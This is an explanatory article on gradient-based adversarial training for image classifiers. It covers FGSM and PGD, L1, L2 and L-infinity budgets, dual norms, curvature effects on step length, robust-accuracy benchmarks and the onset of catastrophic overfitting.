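# Step size, norm and loss in gradient-based adversarial training

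## How an adversarial training example is made

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input to push the network towards a mistake, and the network then learns from the altered input together with its correct label. The method grew out of image classification. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

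Most algorithms that make adversarial training examples follow the gradient of a loss. The user must choose the step size, the norm used to measure the distance between two images, and the loss to increase. These choices affect the examples and therefore the network trained on them.

### The loss and the input gradient

Making an adversarial training example starts with a trained image classifier and a photograph, such as one of a dog. The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. An ordinary image file stores each number as a whole value from 0 to 255, and most training code divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

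The loss is a number that measures how badly the network predicts the correct label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the correct class is "dog", a probability of 0.9 for "dog" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

Ordinary training takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the image. This derivative, called the input gradient, has one entry for every number in the image. A positive entry means that raising that number slightly would raise the loss, and a larger entry means a faster rise. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding derivatives in a network, computes all 3,072 entries in one backward pass.

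*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why a tiny change can matter. If no input may change by more than ε, the most harmful change moves every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. For 3,072 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.01 and a change of 8/255 to each input, the shift is about 0.96. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.02. The gap is wider for larger images because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with its square root.

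Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. A change of 0.007 to each input value made GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a much larger change of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training on such images cut that error rate to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size cut it only to 86.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the direction of the change.

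Linearity may not fully explain adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, saw no consensus on the mechanism and proposed that superposition is responsible. A network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can change many of them slightly until their combined interference overwhelms the relevant one. In toy networks, they found that more overlap generally meant more vulnerability and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and only by an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. In both the linearity and superposition accounts, many small contributions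 add up, and an attack needs only the gradient, whichever account is right.

### Two nested loops

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left(\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and searches S for the change that raises the loss most. The outer loop keeps the altered images fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. The search then repeats on the next batch with the updated weights.

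Neither loop is guaranteed to succeed. A deep network's loss can have many local peaks as the image varies, and a gradient search can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that one gradient search does about as well as another, though it cannot rule out a rare, much higher peak. For the outer loop, they relied on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for improving the whole objective. Real networks violate the theorem's smoothness assumptions and the inner search is only approximate, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their training runs.

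### Norms and the budget

The set S needs a definition of "small". A norm supplies one, by turning a whole list of changes into a single size:

- The **L1 norm** adds up the absolute changes. It resembles a total bill, which an attacker can spend on a few pixels or spread across all of them.
- The **L2 norm** is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
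- The **L-infinity norm** is the largest single change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture it as a limit on each pixel with no limit on how many pixels change.

For an image of just two numbers, the changes of size at most ε fill a diamond under L1, a disc under L2 and a square under L-infinity. With 3,072 numbers the three sizes of one and the same change lie far apart:

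| Change to a 32-by-32 colour image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every number moves by 1/255 | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| One number moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest total change allowed, and the threat norm is the norm used to measure it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes both in its definition of an adversarial example. The most common budget for small images is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets each red, green or blue value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. Older papers often write the same budget as ε = 8.

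The size of a budget can only be interpreted together with its norm. *Mind the box* (2021) lists 0.5 as the standard budget for L2 and uses 12 for L1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, the L2 budget allows each value to change by 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the L1 budget allows about one. Concentrated on as few values as possible, the L1 budget can change twelve of them from the minimum to the maximum.

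### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and his co-authors. It makes an adversarial example under an L-infinity budget as follows:

1. Start at the clean image.
2. Compute the loss for the correct label, and the input gradient.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, plus or minus.
4. Move every number in the image by ε in the direction of its sign.
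5. Clip the result to valid pixel values, from 0 to 1.

Before clipping, the adversarial example is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)). The method uses the entire perturbation budget ε in one step, based only on the gradient at x.

*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses a later variant with a random start. It adds noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε to each pixel value and computes the gradient at the noisy image. It then takes a step of length α, which is set separately from ε, and clips the total change in each pixel value to [−ε, ε].

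### Several steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one. The name is a leftover from minimisation, since the usual attack climbs the loss. For an L-infinity budget it runs like this:

1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Take a step of length α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
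4. Project: if the total change now exceeds the budget, go to the nearest point that respects it. Under L-infinity this means trimming each number's change to lie between −ε and ε.
5. Clip to valid pixel values.
6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Mądry and colleagues trained on small photographs using seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8. For example, the random start might move a pixel value from 100 to 95. If the gradient then points upwards at every step, the value climbs through 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The seventh step would take it to 109, but projection returns it to 108, the highest value the budget allows. A value that began at 253 could not pass 255, the maximum for a pixel.

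Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already used an iterative version without the random start. It changed each pixel value by one level per step and used one clipping formula to enforce both the limit on the perturbation and the limit on valid pixel values. The two limits combine easily under L-infinity because each applies to every pixel value separately. *Mind the box* shows that the limit on valid pixel values matters most under L1, where the larger budget would otherwise allow values well outside the valid range.

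The number in a label such as PGD-7 is the number of steps. A second number is the number of random restarts, so PGD-50-10 runs 50 steps from each of 10 starting points and keeps any perturbation that fools the network. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Wong and colleagues report that training with N steps is typically N times slower than ordinary training, which explains the lasting interest in one-step methods.

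### Up the loss or down it

The attacks above are untargeted, meaning they increase the loss for the correct label and accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack chooses a particular wrong label and decreases the loss for that label, which makes it more likely. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both formulas, with a plus sign for the untargeted attack and a minus sign for the targeted one. Descriptions in words are less reliable. For example, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes FGSM as moving against the gradient, but its own formula adds the signed gradient.

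Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Many of the thousand classes were dog breeds, so an untargeted attack might only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Targeting the least likely class produced more striking errors, such as a dog classified as an airplane.

### The settings someone must choose

Two well-known training recipes for the same task fill in the settings differently:

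| Setting | Mądry and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat norm and budget | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
| Step size | 2/255 | 10/255 |
| Number of steps | 7 | 1 |
| Start point | random | random |
| Step norm | L-infinity (sign of the gradient) | L-infinity (sign of the gradient) |
| Attack loss | same as the training loss | same as the training loss |

The step size is the length of one move, while the budget limits the total change from the original image. Seven steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value by up to 14 levels in total, but it must stay within 8 levels of its original if the budget is 8. The one-step recipe uses a step of 10 levels with the same budget. Its step can be longer than the budget because it begins at a random point, which may be on the other side of the original value. A value that starts 5 levels below its original and moves up by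 10 ends 5 above it. A value that starts 3 above ends 13 above, and projection brings it back to 8 above.

The step norm and the threat norm also don't have to match, though *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes matching them as the usual practice. The step norm determines which direction counts as steepest (for L-infinity, the sign of the gradient), while the threat norm determines where projection sends the result. An attack can take L2 steps, which are proportional to the gradient, and still clip each coordinate of the perturbation to an L-infinity budget. The attack loss can also differ from the loss that trains the weights. For instance, it can compare the correct class's logit directly with the highest logit among the other classes.

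### Measuring robust accuracy

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing that share exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, explains that researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors.

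A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same weights and a fixed budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Robust accuracy should therefore be reported with the attack, norm and budget. When two attacks give different accuracies at the same budget, the lower figure is closer to the network's true robust accuracy.

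RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that withstood the ones before, and sets its own step sizes. Most results come from three collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 images in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (the same size, a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger images, a thousand classes). Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024:

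| Dataset | Threat norm and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and it should be read alongside robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Of every 100 test images, it misclassifies about 6 without an attack and another 18 under attack. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right, so robustness comes with lower accuracy even on unaltered images. Comparing rows of the table takes more care because the attack budgets differ. Under L-infinity, the attack can change each pixel value only half as much for the ImageNet models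 as for the CIFAR models.

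## What theory says about the direction and length of a step

Budgets in different norms are hard to compare, partly because a different attack works best under each norm. A smooth loss is almost linear over a short distance, so a small step δ changes it by about g · δ. Here g is the input gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The steepest step of length α is the δ that maximises g · δ among all steps with norm at most α.

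The answer depends on the norm. Suppose an image has only four numbers, its gradient is (4, −2, 1, 1), and α is 0.1.

### The steepest step in each norm

Under L-infinity, the limit applies to each number separately, so every number should move the full 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the sign step that FGSM takes, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The increase in the loss, or gain, is 0.1 × (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.80.

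Under L2, a single limit applies to all the numbers together, so moving the third leaves less room to move the first. The best step points along the gradient. Dividing the gradient by its L2 length, √22 or about 4.69, and multiplying by 0.1 gives roughly (0.085, −0.043, 0.021, 0.021), for a gain of 0.47.

Under L1, changing any number by a given amount uses the same share of the budget, so the whole step should go to the number with the steepest gradient. The step is (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and the gain is 0.40. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives all three solutions in closed form. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that if several numbers tie for the steepest gradient, an attacker may change any one of them or split the step between them in any proportion. On real images, pixel values are limited, so changing a single number can't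 use up a large L1 budget, and the best step changes several numbers, starting with the largest gradient.

In every case the gain is α times some norm of the gradient: the L1 norm for an L-infinity step, the L2 norm for an L2 step, and the L-infinity norm for an L1 step. Mathematicians call these pairs dual norms. Zhao derives the general rule from Hölder's inequality, which states that g · δ can never exceed the product of the Lp norm of δ and the Lq norm of g when 1/p + 1/q = 1. The steepest step is the one that turns the inequality into an equality:

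$$\delta_i = \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The Lp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. The exponent q − 1 controls how much the size of a gradient entry matters. For L2 the exponent is 1, so a gradient entry four times as large moves its input value four times as far. For L4 it is 1/3, so the same entry moves its input value only about 1.6 times as far. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the step approaches the sign step, which moves every input value with a nonzero gradient entry equally far. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derived FGSM as this limit within a year of the method's publication.

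| Step norm | Step for gradient (4, −2, 1, 1), α = 0.1 | Gain | L2 length of step | Cosine with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100, 0.100) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| L4 | (0.087, −0.069, 0.055, 0.055) | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| L2 | (0.085, −0.043, 0.021, 0.021) | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| L1 | (0.100, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

These formulas assume that the gradient stays constant along the step. For a smooth loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised-gradient step fall short of the best perturbation by an amount of order ε². Halving the budget ε roughly quarters the possible shortfall but only halves the gain in loss, so the formulas are most reliable for small steps.

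The table's comparison favours L-infinity attacks, because a length of 0.1 allows far more change in L-infinity than in the other norms. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) propose a fairer comparison that scales the budget by d to the power 1/p, where d is the number of values in the image. The Lp norm of a perturbation that changes each value by about the same amount grows by this factor. For four values, 0.1 in L-infinity corresponds to 0.2 in L2 and 0.4 in L1. The gains become 0.80, 0.94 and 1.60, which reverses the order, because the larger L2 and L1 budgets permit every perturbation that the L-infinity budget permits, and others besides. With the same scaling, the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 for small colour images corresponds to an L2 budget of 1.74, more than three times the standard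 0.5.

### How far the sign step strays from the gradient

In the four-number example, the sign step has an L2 length of 0.2, twice its L-infinity length. With d nonzero gradient entries, the ratio of the two lengths is √d, which is about 55 for a 32-by-32 colour image and nearly 390 for a typical ImageNet image. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) extends this to other norms. For p of 2 or more, a step of Lp length α has an L2 length of at most α times d to the power (1/2 − 1/p). For the 32-by-32 image, the L2 length is therefore at most about 7α for L4 and 43α for L32, which by this measure is already close to L-infinity.

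The sign step also points in a somewhat different direction from the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

For the gradient (4, −2, 1, 1), this cosine is 8 / (2 × 4.69), or 0.85, an angle of about 31 degrees. Mehouachi and Jabari relate the angle to the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron's wave function spreads. Their version is the squared ratio of the gradient's L1 norm to its L2 norm, and it acts as a count of the entries that matter. It equals 1 if only one entry is nonzero and d if all entries have the same size. In the example it is 64/22, or about 2.9 of the four entries. The cosine is √(participation ratio / d).

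With 3,072 entries, the angle can be much wider. If the entries follow a bell curve around zero, the participation ratio is about 1,950 and the cosine is 0.80, close to the small example. But if 100 entries of equal size hold nearly all of the gradient and the others are tiny, the cosine falls to 0.18 and the angle is about 80 degrees. The sign step then changes almost 3,000 input values by the full amount, which adds very little to the loss.

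Whether the angle between the sign step and the gradient is a defect depends on what limits the attacker. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) treats the angle as a bias that pushes an attack away from the best point. But for a linear loss and an L-infinity budget, no step raises the loss more than the sign step, however wide the angle and despite the sign step's extra L2 length. The angle matters when comparing gains per unit of L2 length. In the example, the sign step gains 4.0 per unit and the gradient step gains 4.69, and the ratio of the two is the cosine of the angle.

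*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) compares sign steps with ordinary gradient steps for minimising a function. Sign steps make faster progress when the gradient is dense, meaning that many entries have similar sizes, and when a few directions have much stronger curvature than the rest and lie roughly along the coordinate axes. The paper confirms the effect of curvature by running each method for 100 steps on artificial quadratic problems. A network's input gradient may not meet these conditions, or may stop meeting them as training goes on.

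Lowering p towards 2 narrows the angle. Mehouachi and Jabari prove this for p of 2 or more and derive a rule for how far to lower it:

$$\cos\theta_p \approx \cos\theta\,\bigl(1+(q-1)\,\Delta H\bigr)$$

Here θ_p is the angle between the Lp step and the gradient, and ΔH, the entropy gap, measures how unevenly the gradient is spread over its entries. Dividing each entry's absolute size by the L1 norm gives shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in the example. The gap is the plain average of −ln(share), which is 1.56, minus the average weighted by the shares, which is 1.21, giving 0.35. Raising the cosine from 0.85 to 0.90 then requires q of about 1.16, or p of about 7. The true cosine at that setting is 0.897, so the approximation is accurate here. In training, the rule can be used to set a separate p for every image with almost no extra computation, because it needs only the gradient the attack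 has already computed.

### Linear classifiers, where the formulas are exact

For a linear classifier the gradient never changes, so the steepest step is the best possible attack. A two-class linear classifier computes the score w · x + b and chooses a class by its sign. Its margin on an image is this score, counted as positive if the classification is correct and negative if it is wrong. The worst L-infinity perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Under any other Lp budget, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers it by ε times the dual norm of the weights.

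If a linear classifier has weights (4, −2, 1, 1) and a margin of 0.6, an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can reduce the margin by 0.80 and cause a mistake. With an L2 budget of 0.1, it can reduce the margin by only 0.47, leaving 0.13. Zhao gives the distance to the nearest mistake as the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, which here is 0.075 in L-infinity, 0.128 in L2 and 0.15 in L1. Extra steps, random starts and a more careful search would not improve on one full-length step for a linear model. Any advantage of multi-step attacks therefore comes from the network's nonlinearity.

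The linear case also explains part of the effect of image size. If weights have a fixed typical size, as Goodfellow and colleagues assume, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation shrinks the weights like 1/√d, so the shift grows like √d instead. If every weight has size 1/√d, a worst-case change of 8/255 per input shifts the score by 1.7 for an image with 3,072 inputs and by about 12 for one with 150,000. Simon-Gabriel's group also proves the same square-root growth for a wide class of deep networks with random initial weights. In their experiments, this growth persisted after ordinary training and after PGD training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

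The dual norm also determines how training on steepest steps affects a network, at least while the steps are short. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider training on equal parts clean and altered images. To first order, the average loss is then the clean loss plus ε/2 times the dual norm of the input gradient. FGSM training therefore acts like a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient. Training on L2 steps acts like a penalty on its L2 norm, which is double backpropagation, a 1991 technique meant to improve accuracy on new data. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* considers the L1 penalty unnatural because it treats some directions of the gradient differently from others. It does, but so does the L-infinity budget from which the penalty follows.

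### What curvature does to a long step

A network's loss bends. Along a fixed direction, a better approximation adds a term for curvature:

$$\text{gain}(\alpha) \approx s\,\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\alpha^2$$

where s is the slope at the start of the step and c is the curvature, negative if the loss bends downwards. The slope along the sign step is the L1 norm of the gradient, 8 in the example. Suppose the curvature has size 100 and bends the loss downwards, so the gain is 8α − 50α². It reaches a peak of 0.32 at α = 0.08. At α = 0.1 it has dropped to 0.30, well below the 0.80 that the linear formula predicts. At 0.16 the gain is gone, and a longer step leaves the loss lower than it was on the clean image.

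Such steps occur in practice. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the examples they produce "abnormal adversarial examples" and finds a few of them in one-step training before robustness collapses.

Calculating the gain separately for each number in the example shows which parts of the step lower the loss. If the curvature is the same in every direction, it is −25 for each number, which adds up to −100 along the sign step. Curvature then reduces the gain from moving any number by 0.1 by 0.125, whatever its gradient. For the number with gradient 4, the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.275. For the number with gradient −2, it falls from 0.20 to 0.075. For each of the two numbers with gradient 1, the reduction is larger than the initial gain of 0.10, so moving them lowers the loss. Leaving them unchanged would raise the total gain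 from 0.30 to 0.35. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument to explain ZeroGrad, a training method that does not move the numbers with the smallest gradients.

Curvature also changes the comparison between norms. With the same curvature, the L2 step of length 0.1 gains 0.34, more than the sign step's 0.30, although its linear gain is little more than half as large. This is because curvature reduces the gain in proportion to the square of the step's L2 length, and the sign step is twice as long in L2. The effect could matter a great deal in high dimensions, because the sign step's L2 length grows with √d. Its size in a given network depends on the curvature along the step's direction, which can't be determined from geometry alone.

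### Estimating the best length from two gradients

When the loss bends downward, the best step length is the slope divided by the size of the curvature. Calculating all the second derivatives of a network's loss would take far too much computation, since there are more than nine million for an image with 3,072 numbers. But an attacker needs only the curvature along the step, which Teymourian and colleagues obtain by comparing the gradients at the step's two ends.

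Let p be the sign of the starting gradient g, and let g′ be the gradient after a trial step of length α. The slope along the step is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p · g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a steady rate, it reaches zero at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

In the example, a trial step of 0.1 changes the slope from 8 to −2. The ratio is −0.25, and the formula gives 0.1 / 1.25 = 0.08, the correct distance to the peak. A shorter trial step of 0.02 changes the slope from 8 to 6, so the ratio is 0.75 and the formula gives 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 again. If the slope stays the same or increases, the loss has no peak ahead, and the best choice is the longest step allowed.

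SORA, the training method built on this formula, adapts it to limit computation and maintain stability. Training already computes a gradient at the altered image to update the weights, and extending that backward pass to the input adds almost no computation. The current batch has already taken its step by then, so SORA applies the result to the next batch, using a running average of the ratio. It also draws a random step length between 0 and α* for each number in the image, caps α* at twice the budget, and replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 in the experiments.

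Teymourian and colleagues argue that the constant numerator leaves the derivation valid as long as the constant is small, but the formula gives the exact peak only if the trial step's length equals that constant. After a trial step of 0.1 in the example, the practical rule would return 0.016 instead of 0.08. The rule is better understood as a way to shorten steps when the slope falls than as an estimate of where the peak lies. With a budget of 8/255, it chooses the maximum step whenever the average slope at the end of a step is at least 68% of the slope at the start, and shortens the step otherwise.

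### Improving the direction by repetition

A different approach fixes the length and corrects the direction. Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss curves upwards throughout the allowed region. The highest point must then lie on the boundary, as the highest points of a bowl lie on its rim. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation δ points the same way as the gradient at the place where it ends:

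$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

The unknown δ appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation is solved iteratively. The first iteration starts at the clean image and gives the normalised-gradient step of length ε. The second computes the gradient at the end of that step, returns to the clean image and takes a full step in the new direction. PGD, by contrast, continues from where the previous step ended.

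The rounds settle on a single answer if

$$K = \frac{2\varepsilon\,\|H\|}{\|g\|_2} < 1$$

where ‖H‖ is the strongest curvature anywhere in the region. With the example's gradient and ε = 0.1, the curvature must stay below about 23. If it is 10, K is 0.43 and each round reduces the distance to the answer to 27% of its previous value or less. One step is therefore nearly enough when the budget is small, the slope steep and the curvature weak. If the gradient has the same direction at both ends of the first step, that step is already the answer.

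The same method works with the general Lp formula for p of 2 or more, but the guarantee weakens as p grows. Under L-infinity, when a gradient entry changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the corresponding entry of the perturbation moves from one end of its allowed range to the other. Mehouachi and Jabari's proof for p above 2 therefore requires every gradient entry to stay a minimum distance from zero, which is a strong condition for a vector with thousands of entries.

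The assumption of upward curvature also needs support. Mehouachi and Jabari split the curvature into an upward part and a remainder that shrinks as the network makes fewer errors, and their plots of the loss around CIFAR-10 training images show upward curvature after ten passes through the training data. But abnormal adversarial examples, where a single step lowers the loss, contradict the assumption. A loss that curves upwards lies above its linear approximation, so a step that the gradient predicts will raise the loss must raise it by at least the predicted amount. If the step lowers the loss instead, the loss must bend downwards somewhere along the way. Upward curvature may describe most images well during healthy training, but the assumption fails in the cases that matter when one-step training goes wrong.

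### What a random start does to the length

In one-step training with a random start, Wong and colleagues add noise before the step and clip the result to the budget. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) calculate the length of the final perturbation.

Take a budget of 8 levels and a step of 10 levels. The noise in one pixel value is equally likely to be anywhere between −8 and 8. If the step goes upwards, the 62.5% of starting points above −2 reach or pass the limit, and clipping leaves them at 8. The other 37.5% end up evenly spread between 2 and 8, where the average squared change is 28. The overall average square is 0.625 × 64 + 0.375 × 28 = 50.5, and its square root is 7.1 levels. For any step size up to 2ε, the same calculation gives

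$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

At α = 10/255 the bound is about 7/255 times √d, compared with 8/255 times √d for FGSM without noise. At α = 16/255 it reaches 8/255 times √d, because a step of twice the budget moves every starting point to the limit. With no step, the noise alone gives 4.6/255 times √d. The proof assumes the noise is still evenly spread once the sign of the gradient is known. This is an approximation, since the attack computes the gradient at the noisy image and the noise can affect the sign.

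A reduction from 8 to 7.1 levels cuts the squared L2 length by 21%, and the error from curvature grows with that square. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation behind the step more accurate. They checked the link between length and accuracy on 512 test images by taking perturbations of 8/255 and resetting varying fractions of the numbers to their original values. This varied the L2 length while keeping the largest single change at 8/255. The linear approximation was much worse for longer perturbations, both in an ordinary network and in an adversarially trained one, and FGSM perturbations had larger errors than random ones. If they are right, a plain FGSM step of 7/255 should train a network about as well as a noisy step of 10/255.

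### Several steps, and whether they reach the boundary

Small steps let an attack respond to curvature. In the example with curvature −25 for each number and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, a single step of 0.1 gains 0.30, while five sign steps of 0.02 gain 0.395, the most that this budget allows. After two steps, the two numbers with gradient 1 have moved by 0.04 and their gradients have dropped to zero, so they stop. The number with gradient −2 stops after four steps, at −0.08. The first number keeps increasing until it reaches the limit on the fifth step, so the final perturbation is (0.1, −0.08, 0.04, 0.04). In a real network the gradients would rarely be exactly zero, and the numbers would move back and forth around these positions instead of stopping.

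Taking the full 0.1 step five times would do worse, because the last three numbers would overshoot on the first step, return to zero on the second and keep alternating. Recomputing the gradient helps only if the steps are short enough to avoid this.

They must not be too short either. From the clean image, N steps of length α can move a number by at most Nα, so an L-infinity attack can reach the boundary only if

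$$N\alpha \ge \varepsilon$$

The same condition holds for other norms when the steps and the budget use the same norm, because the length of a sum of steps can't exceed the sum of their lengths. With four steps of 0.02, the first number in the example would stop at 0.08 and the gain would fall from 0.395 to 0.36. For a budget of 8/255, common settings meet the condition by very different amounts:

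| Steps and step size | Greatest possible movement | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps of 4/255 | 8/255 | 1 |
| 7 steps of 2/255 | 14/255 | 1.75 |
| 10 steps of 1.6/255 | 16/255 | 2 |
| 10 steps of 2/255 | 20/255 | 2.5 |

In the two-step attack, an input value ends where it began if its gradient changes sign between the steps. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) estimates that the length of a perturbation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but this can hold only until projection begins to shorten the perturbation.

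A random start makes the requirement stricter. A number that starts at one end of its range must move 2ε to reach the other, so an attack can reach every corner of the region from every starting point only if Nα is at least 2ε. Seven steps of 2/255 fall slightly short, because a number that starts at −8/255 can get no further than +6/255. Starting values are spread evenly over the range, so one in eight is too far from the upper limit to reach it. Falling short of the boundary does no harm when the loss peaks inside the region, as it does for three of the four numbers in the example.

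### Training changes the surface

Every result about the best step treats the network as fixed. This is reasonable for an attack on a finished model, but adversarial training updates the weights after each batch, and the updates depend on the attack's steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a guarantee for the beginning of training. In a one-layer convolutional network with random weights and very many filters and image patches, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a noisy copy is at least 0.5, and close to 1 for small budgets. One-step attacks should therefore work well at first. The guarantee depends on the random weights, so it does not apply to the network that training produces. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes later failures to the movement of the weights, which formulas for a single step leave out.

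The running example shows how training could go wrong. Suppose the network trains only on sign steps of length 0.1, and the loss initially rises in a straight line with slope 8, for a gain of 0.80. Training can reduce this gain to 0.30 either by lowering the slope to 3, which makes the network less sensitive at every distance, or by leaving the slope at 8 and adding downward curvature of 100. Both changes give the same training loss because they give the same loss at the clean image and at the altered one. Halfway along the step, though, the gain is 0.15 on the flatter surface and 0.275 on the curved one. If the curvature increases to 160, the gain at 0.1 disappears and the network appears perfectly robust to the attack it trains on, but a step of half the length still raises the loss by 0.20.

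## What is measured inside networks when one-step training fails

Real training runs fail in much the same way as the running example. Wong and colleagues found that a network trained on one-step attacks can build up robustness for many epochs (passes through the training images) and then lose it almost at once, while still resisting the attack used in training. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

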